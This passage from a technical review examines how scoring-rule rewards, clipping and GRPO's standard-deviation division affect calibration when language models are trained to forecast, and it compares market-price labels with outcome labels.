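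Training with Beta(8,8) improved the log score and calibration little because the rule almost ignores errors at low probabilities. Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so many good forecasts are low. When a question resolves no, rollouts that forecast 0.05 and 0.15 receive rewards that differ by only about 0.0001, so the model probably learned very little from many questions.

This may also explain why the Beta(8,8) model did worse on the Beta(8,8) score than the other four trained models. The spherical and Beta(2,8) models also each did worse on their own training score than both the log and Brier models. So the rule used to evaluate a model is not necessarily the best one to train it with.

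The rules also led to answers of very different lengths. Training with Beta(8,8) produced answers about seven times as long as training with the spherical score, but the extra length didn't improve the forecasts. The Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as much as the log-trained one, so its higher AUC-ROC could have come from the extra reasoning and not directly from the rule. The models had the same number of updates and rollouts but used different amounts of compute per update.

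### How much of the ranking is luck

The ranking of the four better rules depends on whether the forecast is a single answer or the median of five. With one answer per question, the model trained with Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score, 0.1653, and the model trained with the log score was fourth with 0.1665. With the median of five answers, the model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1610) and the best log score (−0.5029).

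Each row of the main table comes from a single training run, so Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. The seed controls the random parts of a run, and comparing seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

| Average of three runs | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reward | 0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.0426 | 0.7395 |
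| Brier reward | 0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.0655 | 0.7395 |

The Brier-trained model's lead in AUC-ROC disappeared, and the log-trained model had a slightly better Brier score. The three Brier-trained runs scored between 0.1635 and 0.1682. That range is wider than the spread among the best four rules in the main table, so the single-run experiment can't rank those four. Beta(8,8) scored outside the range, but it also had only one run.

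The evidence that log training improves calibration is stronger. Two of the three log-trained runs had an ECE close to 0.03, but the third had an ECE of 0.063, which is within the Brier-trained runs' range of 0.059 to 0.073. All three log-trained runs scored better than all three Brier-trained runs on the log score, which would happen one time in twenty if the rule made no difference.

All of these results come from one model and one dataset. The learning rate and other settings were also the same for every rule, and tuning them for each rule could change the ranking.

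The comparison in AlphaBet favored the Brier reward instead. Ye and colleagues trained one version of their agent with each reward, without dividing the advantages by their standard deviation. After 39 training steps, the Brier-trained version had both the better Brier score (0.673 against 0.687, on the scale from 0 to 2) and the better log score (−1.515 against −1.542). Part of the difference came from unreadable answers, which received the worst possible score. The log-trained version gave 13 of them in 3,188 attempts and the Brier-trained version gave 3. The ten extra failures account for about 0.004 of the difference in Brier score and 0.017 of the difference in log score, leaving a log-score difference of only about 0.01. Each version had a single run, and most of the questions had several options, so this result doesn't contradict the three-seed comparison on binary questions.

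### Clipping probabilities

The log score is minus infinity if a model gives a probability of 0 to something that happens. One such answer would make the group's average reward infinite and the update meaningless. Developers prevent this by *clipping*, which means replacing any forecast beyond a chosen limit with that limit. Turtel and colleagues used limits of 0.001 and 0.999 in both the scoring-rule experiments and Future-as-Label. The Brier score is never worse than 1 on a binary question, so it doesn't need clipping.

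Clipping forecasts at both ends keeps the log score proper but no longer strictly proper. If an event has a true probability of 0.0005 and the lower limit is 0.001, the rule treats every report from 0 to 0.001 as 0.001, so they all earn the best available expected score. The score therefore doesn't reward the true probability over other reports in that range, though it gives no advantage to reports outside it.

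A slightly different safeguard does reward dishonest reports. Ye and colleagues left the forecast unchanged and applied a floor of 0.001 only to the probability of the outcome that occurred. A model that reports 0 then gets a perfect score if the event doesn't happen, and if it does happen, the model is penalised only as if it had reported 0.001. Ye and colleagues prove that when an event's true probability is below the floor, reporting 0 earns a better expected score than reporting the true probability.

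The problem also affects true probabilities somewhat above the floor. For a binary event with a true probability of 0.002, reporting the true probability gives an expected log score of −0.0144, while reporting 0 gives −0.0138. Reporting 0 scores better up to a true probability of about 0.0027. The gain on any one binary question is at most about 0.001, so it would hardly affect ordinary forecasts, but it could matter for a model meant to estimate very small risks. AlphaBet's main training avoided the problem by using the Brier reward.

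The limit also determines how strongly the log score discourages false certainty. Suppose a model says 0 for events that actually happen 1% of the time. With a limit of 0.001, this raises the average loss per question by 0.014 compared with reporting 0.01. With a limit of one in a million, which *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses, the increase is 0.082. Under the Brier score, it is only 0.0001. Log scores calculated with different limits therefore aren't comparable if any forecast is closer to 0 or 1 than the larger limit allows.

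Clipping forecasts at 0.001 also removes one of the log score's main advantages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, but after clipping, forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million receive the same reward.

Developers who loosen the limit need more accurate labels. If a resolver wrongly records a yes, a forecast of 0.001 has a log loss of 6.9, about 13 times the log-trained model's average on test questions. With a limit of one in a million, the loss could reach 13.8. Under the Brier score, the same wrong label produces six times the average loss, and loosening the limit would barely increase it. Paleka and colleagues report that an automatic resolver in earlier work made errors on 1% to 5% of questions, far more often than one in a thousand. In their model of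 label errors, even a 1% error rate justifies keeping forecasts between about 0.02 and 0.98.

### Matching the penalty for unreadable answers

The spherical and beta scores also need a penalty for unreadable answers that fits each score's range. Turtel and colleagues gave unreadable answers 0 under the spherical score, which is never negative.

Turtel and colleagues scored unreadable answers −1 under both beta rules, as they did under Brier. The worst valid score under Beta(8,8) is about −0.5, so the penalty for an unreadable answer was about twice that for the worst possible forecast, whereas under Brier the two were equal. They acknowledge that the penalties have different effects under different rules, but doubt that this affected the comparison, because so few answers were unreadable.

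A developer who switches scoring rules without changing a fixed deduction for formatting errors also changes how strongly training enforces the format. AlphaBet deducts up to 1 point, which is half the range of its Brier reward (−2 to 0) but only about a seventh of the range of its log reward (−6.9 to 0).

### When to use Brier and when to use log

The main practical argument for the Brier score is that it tends to make training steadier. Mantic trained the same base model as Turtel and colleagues and, according to Thinking Machines, found the Brier reward more stable than the log reward. Mantic suggests this is because the Brier score is bounded, which makes the updates less variable. The account doesn't show how large the difference was, because it includes no results from the log runs. A clipped log reward can also work. Turtel and colleagues' models trained with one completed 200 updates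 and forecast at least as well as their Brier-trained models.

A bounded rule is also easier to combine with other rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that must give both an answer and its confidence, with a bonus for a correct answer. It proves that if the confidence is scored with an unbounded rule such as the log score, the model can get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

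The argument for the log score is that it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. On Future-as-Label's generated questions, the untrained Qwen3-235B beat a constant forecast of 0.50 on the Brier score (0.2260 against 0.25) but did worse on the log score (−0.7138 against −0.693). Training with the log score raised the smaller Qwen3-32B's log score on the same questions from −0.7166 to −0.5978.

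The Brier score also gives little credit for skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives the base rate on the other questions scores about 0.125. One who gives the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions scores about 0.10, which is better. The log score narrows the gap, but the second forecaster still scores better. If that forecaster's improvement comes from calibrated forecasts of about 0.18 and 0.82, the average log scores are −0.347 for the first forecaster and −0.338 for the second. In addition to using the log score, a developer who cares mainly about rare events would therefore need to include more of them in the training set or give them extra weight.

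On questions with more than two options, the log score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the rest. Suppose the first of three options happens. A forecast of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has a Brier score of 0.50. A forecast of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.41, although it gave the actual outcome a lower probability. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* concludes that the Brier and spherical scores rank forecasters poorly compared with the log score.

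For ordinary news questions with automatically resolved outcomes, the Brier score is the safer reward, especially for a team that hasn't yet found stable training settings. The log score suits forecasts of epidemics, defaults or outbreaks of war, where people may act on a probability of 2% and would be misled by a forecast of 0. The log score needs carefully checked labels and a clipping limit well below the smallest probability that matters.

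Developers can test a model with scores other than the one used as its training reward. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. Mantic trained its model on the Brier score and evaluated it on a rescaled log score, which would have revealed any confident mistakes that the training reward had barely penalized.

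## How training produces overconfidence, and how to prevent it

A strictly proper score gives honest probabilities the highest average reward, but a model learns to report them only if its updates follow that average. The original GRPO's updates don't, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this *standard-deviation division* makes models overconfident about uncertain outcomes, even when the reward is strictly proper.

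### Why the division is harmless in mathematics

On a mathematics problem, a rollout earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With these rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes how strongly the model trains on each problem, but not which answer is best. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximises an increasing function of the model's chance of answering correctly.

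Dividing by the standard deviation can do harm when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as an answer's true quality plus noise. When answers differ little in true quality, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise. Removing the division improved a model's writing when a second model supplied the rewards, but made little difference when the rewards were free of noise.

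Forecasting rewards are very noisy because each depends on a single outcome. The forecasts become biased because the spread of the rewards also depends on which outcome occurs.

### How the division changes the target

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and four rollouts forecast 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the rewards after a yes range from −0.16 to −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.057. After a no, they range from −0.81 to −0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.168. Dividing the advantages by these standard deviations multiplies them by about 18 after a yes and about 6 after a no, so the weight of a yes relative to a no is three times what it should be.

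| Forecast | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without the division, training favours the true probability and discourages 0.9. With it, training favours 0.9 most and slightly discourages 0.7.

Bereket and Leskovec derive the general expression. Let q be the true probability, and let R₁(p) and R₀(p) be the rewards for a forecast p after a yes and after a no. The model's average rewards in the two cases are μ₁ and μ₀. The true advantage of p is

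q(R₁(p) − μ₁) + (1 − q)(R₀(p) − μ₀).

With the division, the expected advantage is approximately

q(R₁(p) − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − q)(R₀(p) − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε),

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the expected standard deviations of a group's rewards after a yes and after a no, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The approximation assumes a large group and ignores the connection between a group's average and its standard deviation.

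The second expression is proportional to the advantage the model would receive if the event had a different probability. The odds for that probability are the true odds, q/(1 − q), multiplied by σ₀/σ₁. In the example, odds of 7 to 3 become about 6.9 to 1, so training pushes the model towards a forecast of 0.87 instead of 0.7.

In a group of only two rollouts, the division gives the better forecast an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however much their scores differ. The method therefore has the same flaw as ranking pairs by closeness to the outcome.

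### Why the error grows during training

As the model's forecasts move toward the target, the target becomes more extreme. Once the four rollouts forecast 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the standard deviations are 0.014 after a yes and 0.098 after a no, and the target rises from 0.87 to 0.94.

If the rollouts lie close together around a forecast p, then σ₀/σ₁ is approximately p/(1 − p), so the odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. When the true probability is 0.7, the target is always higher than the current forecast, so the forecasts keep rising towards 1. When the true probability is below 0.5, they keep falling towards 0. The ratio is the same for the Brier and log scores, so switching between them does not prevent this drift.

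Bereket and Leskovec estimated the bias by simulating groups of 1,000 forecasts, using the log score and a true probability of 0.7. When the forecasts were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, there was almost no bias, because the rewards varied equally after either outcome. The bias appeared when the forecasts clustered around 0.7, and was largest when they were close to 1. The pattern was similar with the Brier score. A model can therefore improve at first and become overconfident later, so a very short trial run may not reveal the problem.

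### Two experiments with uncertain outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the algorithms on 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities they knew. The questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own chance of a yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers that produced a forecast from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category.

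The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, to predict results from a biology laboratory. Given a gene and a pattern of activity in human cells, the model estimated the probability that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern. Half of the correct answers were yes, and the test questions were about genes whose suppression was not in the training data. Both experiments used the log score as the reward.

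They compared GRPO, with and without the division, to two algorithms that do not divide. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, and PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the reward.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, genes | AUC-ROC, simulation | AUC-ROC, genes | Accuracy, simulation | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
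| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the simulation, standard GRPO ended at 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and at 0.01 for every category below it, as the calculation above predicts. Accuracy did not change, because it depends only on whether a forecast is on the correct side of 0.5. But AUC-ROC fell, because a model with only two answers can't distinguish an event with a 55% chance from one with a 95% chance. If true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model's expected Brier score would be about 0.245, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.50 and 0.167 for answering with the true probability.

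The experiments also rule out another possible cause of overconfidence, GRPO's limit on how far each batch can change the model. In the simulation, the researchers tried a typical limit and one 200 times tighter, and neither noticeably changed any algorithm's calibration.

The gene result shows what standard GRPO produces after long training, not the best model it can produce. Bereket and Leskovec deliberately tested a copy from the 15th pass through the data, although reward on held-out questions had begun to fall early in training. An earlier copy would probably have been less overconfident.

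### The same error in news forecasting

The Polymarket study by Turtel and colleagues found a similar difference on news questions. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% after training without the division. Many of the standard version's forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. One of its answers included "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", but the possibility of missing something is a reason to give a probability below 1.

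A model can make many extreme forecasts without being overconfident, because some events are nearly certain. Training on the larger question set, with the scorer that penalises gibberish, raised the share of extreme forecasts to 13.1%, but the models from that stage were better calibrated than the untrained one. The forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 are stronger evidence of overconfidence, since few questions about future news justify them.

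Part of the gap between 39.3% and 7.9% may also come from the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which was the same in both versions. With the division, the reward contributes several times more to the update, so the same penalty restrains the model less. The AlphaBet study avoids this complication because it used no such penalty.

### Questions with several options

Ye and colleagues extend the analysis from binary questions to questions with any number of options. If option k has true probability q(k), and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens, then in a large group the division moves the target to

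q̃(k) = [q(k)/(σ(k) + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j)/(σ(j) + ε)].

The target remains correct only if the rewards have the same standard deviation whichever option happens. Suppose three options have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, respectively, the target becomes 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, which is overconfident. If they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the target becomes 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33, which is too flat and ranks the least likely option second.

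Ye and colleagues prove that the target becomes sharper, or at least no flatter, whenever the rewards vary least for the most likely options. This condition tends to hold once a model favours the right option. Binary forecasts can also flatten if the model starts on the wrong side of 0.5. If an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the rollouts forecast 0.1 to 0.4, the target is 0.44. Training still moves the model in the right direction, but at first towards a number that is too low.

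To test the effect, the team trained AlphaBet four times, once with the division and once without it for each of the two rewards. The table shows the results after 39 training steps, with Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Reward | Division | Unreadable answers (of 3,188) | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 3 | 0.673 | −1.515 |
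| Log | Yes | 10 | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | No | 13 | 0.687 | −1.542 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Unreadable answers account for about half of the 0.09 difference under the Brier reward and none of it under the log reward.

Ye and colleagues also compared each pair of models only on forecasts where both gave usable answers. The versions trained without the division still had significantly better Brier and log scores, while accuracy did not differ significantly. The division mainly harmed calibration and had little effect on discrimination. Models trained with it were overconfident, so in practice the distortion pushed forecasts toward 0 or 1, although in theory it can also push them toward 50%.

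Like the proof about subtracting the average, this proof assumes that rollouts share the same evidence, which AlphaBet's don't. The ablation tests the case where they don't, but with only one run per setting.

### Removing the division safely

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's average and leave out the division, as several of the studies above did. However, groups with large errors then produce large updates, and Turtel and colleagues warn that this makes training more sensitive to outliers. The Brier score limits this problem because it is bounded.

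Developers who want larger or smaller updates can multiply every advantage by the same constant, which leaves the target unchanged. Increasing ε weakens the distortion. In the first worked example, raising ε from nearly zero to 1 moves the target from 0.87 back to 0.72. Leaving out the division is better because it removes the distortion completely.

### Training too long and repeating questions

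Lee and colleagues warn that training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data. They regard such forecasts as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggest stopping training early. They cite the Polymarket study, but its models saw each question only once, so repetition can't explain their extreme forecasts, and the division is a better explanation.

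Repetition can still cause overconfidence if the model memorises outcomes, but it does not always do so. In the gene experiment, the version without the division had an ECE of only 0.036 on new questions after 15 passes. Bereket and Leskovec chose that copy because it had the highest reward on held-out questions.

Developers can tell the two causes apart by comparing the model's forecasts on new questions with its forecasts on questions it was trained on. A model that has memorised outcomes will be confident and right on the old questions but overconfident on the new ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the model overconfident even on new questions, so training on more questions, using each only once, will not prevent this.

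### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

A KL penalty discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. It uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty can slow the drift towards extreme forecasts, but it doesn't correct a biased update. In the gene experiment, standard GRPO became badly overconfident despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. AlphaBet had no KL penalty, and leaving out the division was enough to prevent overconfidence.

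A strong penalty can also preserve errors that the reference model already has. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the reference model answers 0.95 ten times as often as 0.70. Answering 0.70 gives an expected Brier score 0.0625 better than answering 0.95. If the answer consists only of the number, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of answering 0.70 rather than 0.95 by e^(0.0625/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the model would still answer 0.95 about five times as often as 0.70. With β = 0.005, it would almost never answer 0.95.

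The reference model matters as much as the weight. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues regularly replaced the reference with the current model. This limits sudden changes, but over a long run the model can still drift any distance from where it started.

Lee and colleagues also propose penalizing forecasts that differ from prediction-market prices. The penalty would discourage extreme forecasts where the market is uncertain, but it would also teach the model some of the market's mistakes. It works only for questions that have a market.

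### Models that hedge towards 0.5

Models that have not been trained on outcomes are often underconfident. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that combines ten forecasts from a language model with web search. The paper reports that the model might answer 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85, or 0.95 when the outcome is certain, and that changing the prompt did little to fix this.

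In one example, the question is whether the swimmer César Cielo will still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model estimated a 0.13% chance per week that someone would break it, which implies about a 99.4% chance that the record would last the month. The model then allowed for major competitions and other small risks, and lowered its answer from 98% to 97% as a hedge.

Their other example is weaker. The model gave a bond index a 60% chance of rising over a month, close to its historical rate of 61%, and the index rose. A single rise does not show that 60% was too low.

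Alur and colleagues suspect the hedging comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its replies. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues made a similar guess about safety training. Neither team tested its explanation by comparing versions of a model with and without that training.

Averaging forecasts can also produce hedging. If each forecaster has seen different evidence, the average can be too cautious even when every individual is well calibrated. Alur and colleagues found that the same kind of correction also improved the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The correction that worked best for those forecasts was almost the same as the one the team used for its own system. The need for a correction therefore doesn't prove that the language model itself is hedging.

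### Correcting forecasts after training

The usual correction, *Platt scaling*, passes every forecast through the same curve. It takes the log-odds of the forecast, log(p/(1 − p)), multiplies them by a slope a, adds a constant b, and converts the result back to a probability. When b = 0, the corrected forecast is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

A slope above 1 corrects hedging by moving forecasts away from 0.5, while a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by moving them towards 0.5. Alur and colleagues used a slope of √3, or about 1.73, which they took from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. This slope changes a forecast of 0.60 to 0.67, 0.80 to 0.92 and 0.95 to 0.994.

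On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the curve to the other questions in the same set gave a similar score of 0.1071. Fitting it to Halawi and colleagues' older questions improved the score only to 0.1104, so a curve fitted to a different set of questions may achieve only part of the possible gain.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, applied the fixed slope of √3 to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with news search, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Both the model and the questions differed from those in the earlier work, so the result doesn't show which of them made the slope unsuitable. If a forecaster is already calibrated, any slope other than 1 worsens its expected Brier score. For example, a slope of √3 changes a forecast of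 0.80 to 0.92, which adds about 0.014 to the expected score if 0.80 was correct.

The correction also made related forecasts less consistent. If three options each have a probability of one third, a slope of √3 reduces each to 0.23, and the total falls from 1 to 0.69. Yuan and colleagues found that a small model trained to revise groups of related forecasts together did better. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% when given the original forecaster's reasoning as well as its probabilities, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. Most of the gain therefore came from the reasoning, which a curve applied to the probabilities cannot use.

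When questions come from several sources, one correction curve may not suit them all. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a version with a shared slope and a separate adjustment for each source, which a penalty keeps small. It also reports a weakness in its own test. Each forecast is corrected with a curve fitted to all the others, but these can include forecasts of the same event made on different dates. In that case the curve has been fitted to the outcome it is tested on, so the measured improvement may be too large. Keeping all forecasts of one event together, in either the fitting set or the test set, avoids this.

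Platt scaling cannot undo all the damage caused by dividing by the standard deviation. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, a slope of about 0.24 would turn the forecasts of 0.01 and 0.99 into 0.25 and 0.75. By the same calculation as before, the expected Brier score would improve from 0.245 to about 0.188, still worse than a perfect forecaster's 0.167. Platt scaling corrects equal forecasts equally, so it can't separate questions to which the model now gives the same forecast. It is better to prevent overconfidence during training and use Platt scaling afterwards only if forecasts on held-out questions are still miscalibrated.

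### Signs to watch during training

Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence in the simulation, the gene task and AlphaBet. Developers who test saved copies of a model on held-out questions therefore need to check ECE alongside accuracy. If ECE rises while accuracy stays the same, the model is probably getting worse at stating its probabilities.

A high share of forecasts below 0.1 or above 0.9 is an early warning of overconfidence, especially if many are exactly 0 or 1. The next step is to check how often those forecasts are wrong. If 200 of them have an average confidence of 95%, about ten should be wrong. Thirty wrong forecasts would be strong evidence of overconfidence, provided the questions are about unrelated events.

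A *reliability plot* shows whether forecasts are overconfident or hedged. For each group of similar forecasts, it plots the share of events that happened against the average forecast. Perfect calibration puts the points on the diagonal. Overconfidence puts the points for low forecasts above the diagonal and those for high forecasts below it, while hedging does the reverse. A Platt slope fitted to the same questions summarizes this in one number, which is below 1 for overconfidence and above 1 for hedging.

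Small changes in ECE may be due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.04 on 500 questions split into ten equal groups, if its forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the 1,265 questions of the Polymarket study, the market's prices had an ECE of 0.043. A rise from 0.04 to 0.05 on a few hundred questions is therefore no reason to stop a run. Bereket and Leskovec measured values above 0.2, which are far too large to be due to chance.

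## The noise in single outcomes, and other labels that have been tried

Even when training updates are unbiased, each one depends on a single outcome, which gives little information about how good the forecast was. Some researchers have therefore replaced or supplemented outcomes with market prices, open-ended answers or assessments of the model's reasoning.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose events have a true probability of 0.70, and one forecaster always predicts 0.70 while another always predicts 0.60. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when an event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. On average it is better by only 0.01, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09 per question. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

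Even then, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many questions.

In general, if the true probability is q and the worse forecast is off by d, it takes 16q(1 − q)/d² questions for the expected difference in score to reach two standard errors. Halving the error quadruples the number of questions, so distinguishing a true probability of 0.70 from a forecast of 0.65 takes about 1,340. Outcomes of rare events are less noisy, so about 76 questions are enough to distinguish a true probability of 0.05 from a forecast of 0.15.

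The same arithmetic limits what a model can learn from training. If forecasts on 10,000 questions all share one error, such as being too high by the same amount, outcomes can reveal an error of about 0.02. If only 100 of the questions concern central banks, an error specific to central banks has to be about 0.18 to stand out as clearly. A model can therefore learn general habits from outcomes much more reliably than it can learn about a narrow subject. Asking about each event on several dates adds forecasts to train on, but no new outcomes.

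### Arithmetic problems with random labels

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis posted in June 2026, used arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 to test the effect of this noise. Levy trained three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The first received more reward the closer its answer was to the correct one. For the second, Levy treated the correct answer as a probability and drew a random label from it, so a problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of being labeled 100 and a 40% chance of being labeled 0. The third received reward only for using the right format.

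The random labels imitate forecasting because 60 is still the best answer on average, even though the label is never 60. The version trained on correct answers got about 75% of the problems right, and the format-only version got about 67.5%. Two runs with random labels differed only in the random draws, but one scored closer to 75% and the other closer to 67.5%. Over several runs of 512 examples, random labels led to an average of about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so they usually did slightly worse than the format-only version.

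Levy concludes that a model can probably learn from outcomes, but that true probabilities would make training faster by orders of magnitude. However, 512 examples is a small number by the calculation above. Levy also used the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and according to a note added to the thesis in October 2026, this weakens the results for outcomes. The division would have distorted only the version with random labels, since the correct answer to a given problem never varies. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from noise and how much from biased updates.

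Random outcomes also differ from ordinary labelling mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematics did measurably worse when 20–30% of the labels were noisy, and that improved algorithms didn't make up the loss. A wrong label in mathematics rewards a wrong answer, but a proper scoring rule applied to correctly recorded outcomes still favours the true probability on average, so adding more questions helps.

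Levy also trained models on real outcomes, using resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus. The models had up to 14 billion weights and could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. They consistently ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noise. But if about 30% of the questions resolved yes, as on Metaculus generally, roughly 84 outcomes would be enough to show that always answering 30% beats always answering 50%. Noise alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the training set was tiny or evenly split between yes and no outcomes.

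### Training on market prices

Levy's main experiment used market prices as labels instead. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 0.70, which can serve as an estimate of the true probability. Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume and used a web-connected model to summarise the relevant news for each. The reward was m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p), where m is the market price and p is the model's forecast. This is the expected log score if m is the true probability, and it is highest when p equals m.

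| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

After one pass through the data, the small models agreed with the market better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, a much larger model from 2024. Model size made no clear difference to the final score, and Levy infers that the short summaries limited performance. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models did.

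The improvement looks less impressive beside constant forecasts. Always answering 0.50 would score −0.693 whatever the prices, far better than any of the untrained Qwen models and not much worse than Claude. If the average price was 0.12, always answering 0.12 would score about −0.37, within the range of the trained models' scores. Levy reports neither the average price nor the score of a constant forecast, so the models may have learned mainly that most of these markets had low prices.

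Some labels may not have involved forecasting. One question was whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by 11 July 2025, but the model's news summary dates from October. The summary included the false claim that the event had met the market's criteria, and the model gave a probability of 100% when the market price was 0.6%. Levy argues in a later note that this isn't leakage, because traders had the same later information. That is fair, but agreement with this price measures how well a model interprets reports of past events.

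The note also reports that eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price or something close to it. Four of these were in the main experiment, which is too few to explain the lead over Claude. Levy regrets not separating the training and test questions by date.

### What agreement with a market can show

A model gets the best possible score on Levy's measure by copying the market, and it loses reward if it improves on the market's forecast. Suppose a market says 0.60 when the true probability is 0.70. A forecast of 0.60 scores −0.673, while a forecast of 0.70 scores −0.696. Levy's results therefore show that the models came closer to market prices, but finding out whether they became better at predicting events would require scoring them against outcomes.

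Prices also contain errors. Xu and colleagues list thin trading, herding and mistakes by participants as sources. Lee and colleagues describe choosing between price and outcome labels as a trade-off between bias and variance. A price varies less than an outcome but may be systematically wrong, while the average of many outcomes converges on the true probability.

The earlier comparison of 0.60 and 0.70 illustrates this. The table gives the number of questions needed for squared error to favour 0.70 by two standard errors when the true probability is 0.70.

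| Label | If the market says 0.70 | If the market says 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 336 | 336 |
| Market price | 1 | Never |
| Average of outcome and price | 84 | 525 |

If the market price is right, using it as the label lets training favour the right forecast with just one question. If every price is too low by 0.06, training favours the wrong forecast however many questions there are. Averaging the outcome and the price takes fewer questions than using the outcome alone when the market is accurate, but more when it isn't.

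Lee and colleagues also consider prices from after the prediction date. Their example is a December 2023 question about whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight before June 2024. A February price would reflect the results of any tests before then but not the final outcome. In their simulation, these intermediate prices were sometimes the best labels when there was a moderate number of similar events. The simulation involved only averaging labels to estimate a probability, not training a model.

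Later market prices could supply labels for questions that haven't resolved. Where no market exists, Lee and colleagues suggest labeling the model's earlier forecast with a later one it makes after seeing more news. This works only if the later forecast is accurate enough, and the model would be trained on any systematic error in it.

The thesis attributes the weaker results of outcome training elsewhere to noisy labels, but larger studies have since produced clear gains from training on outcomes. Turtel and colleagues found gains in their scoring-rule experiments, and Ye and colleagues obtained theirs with AlphaBet from only 1,028 events. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports higher accuracy and a 31% fall in calibration error for a 35-billion-weight model trained on binary prediction-market questions.

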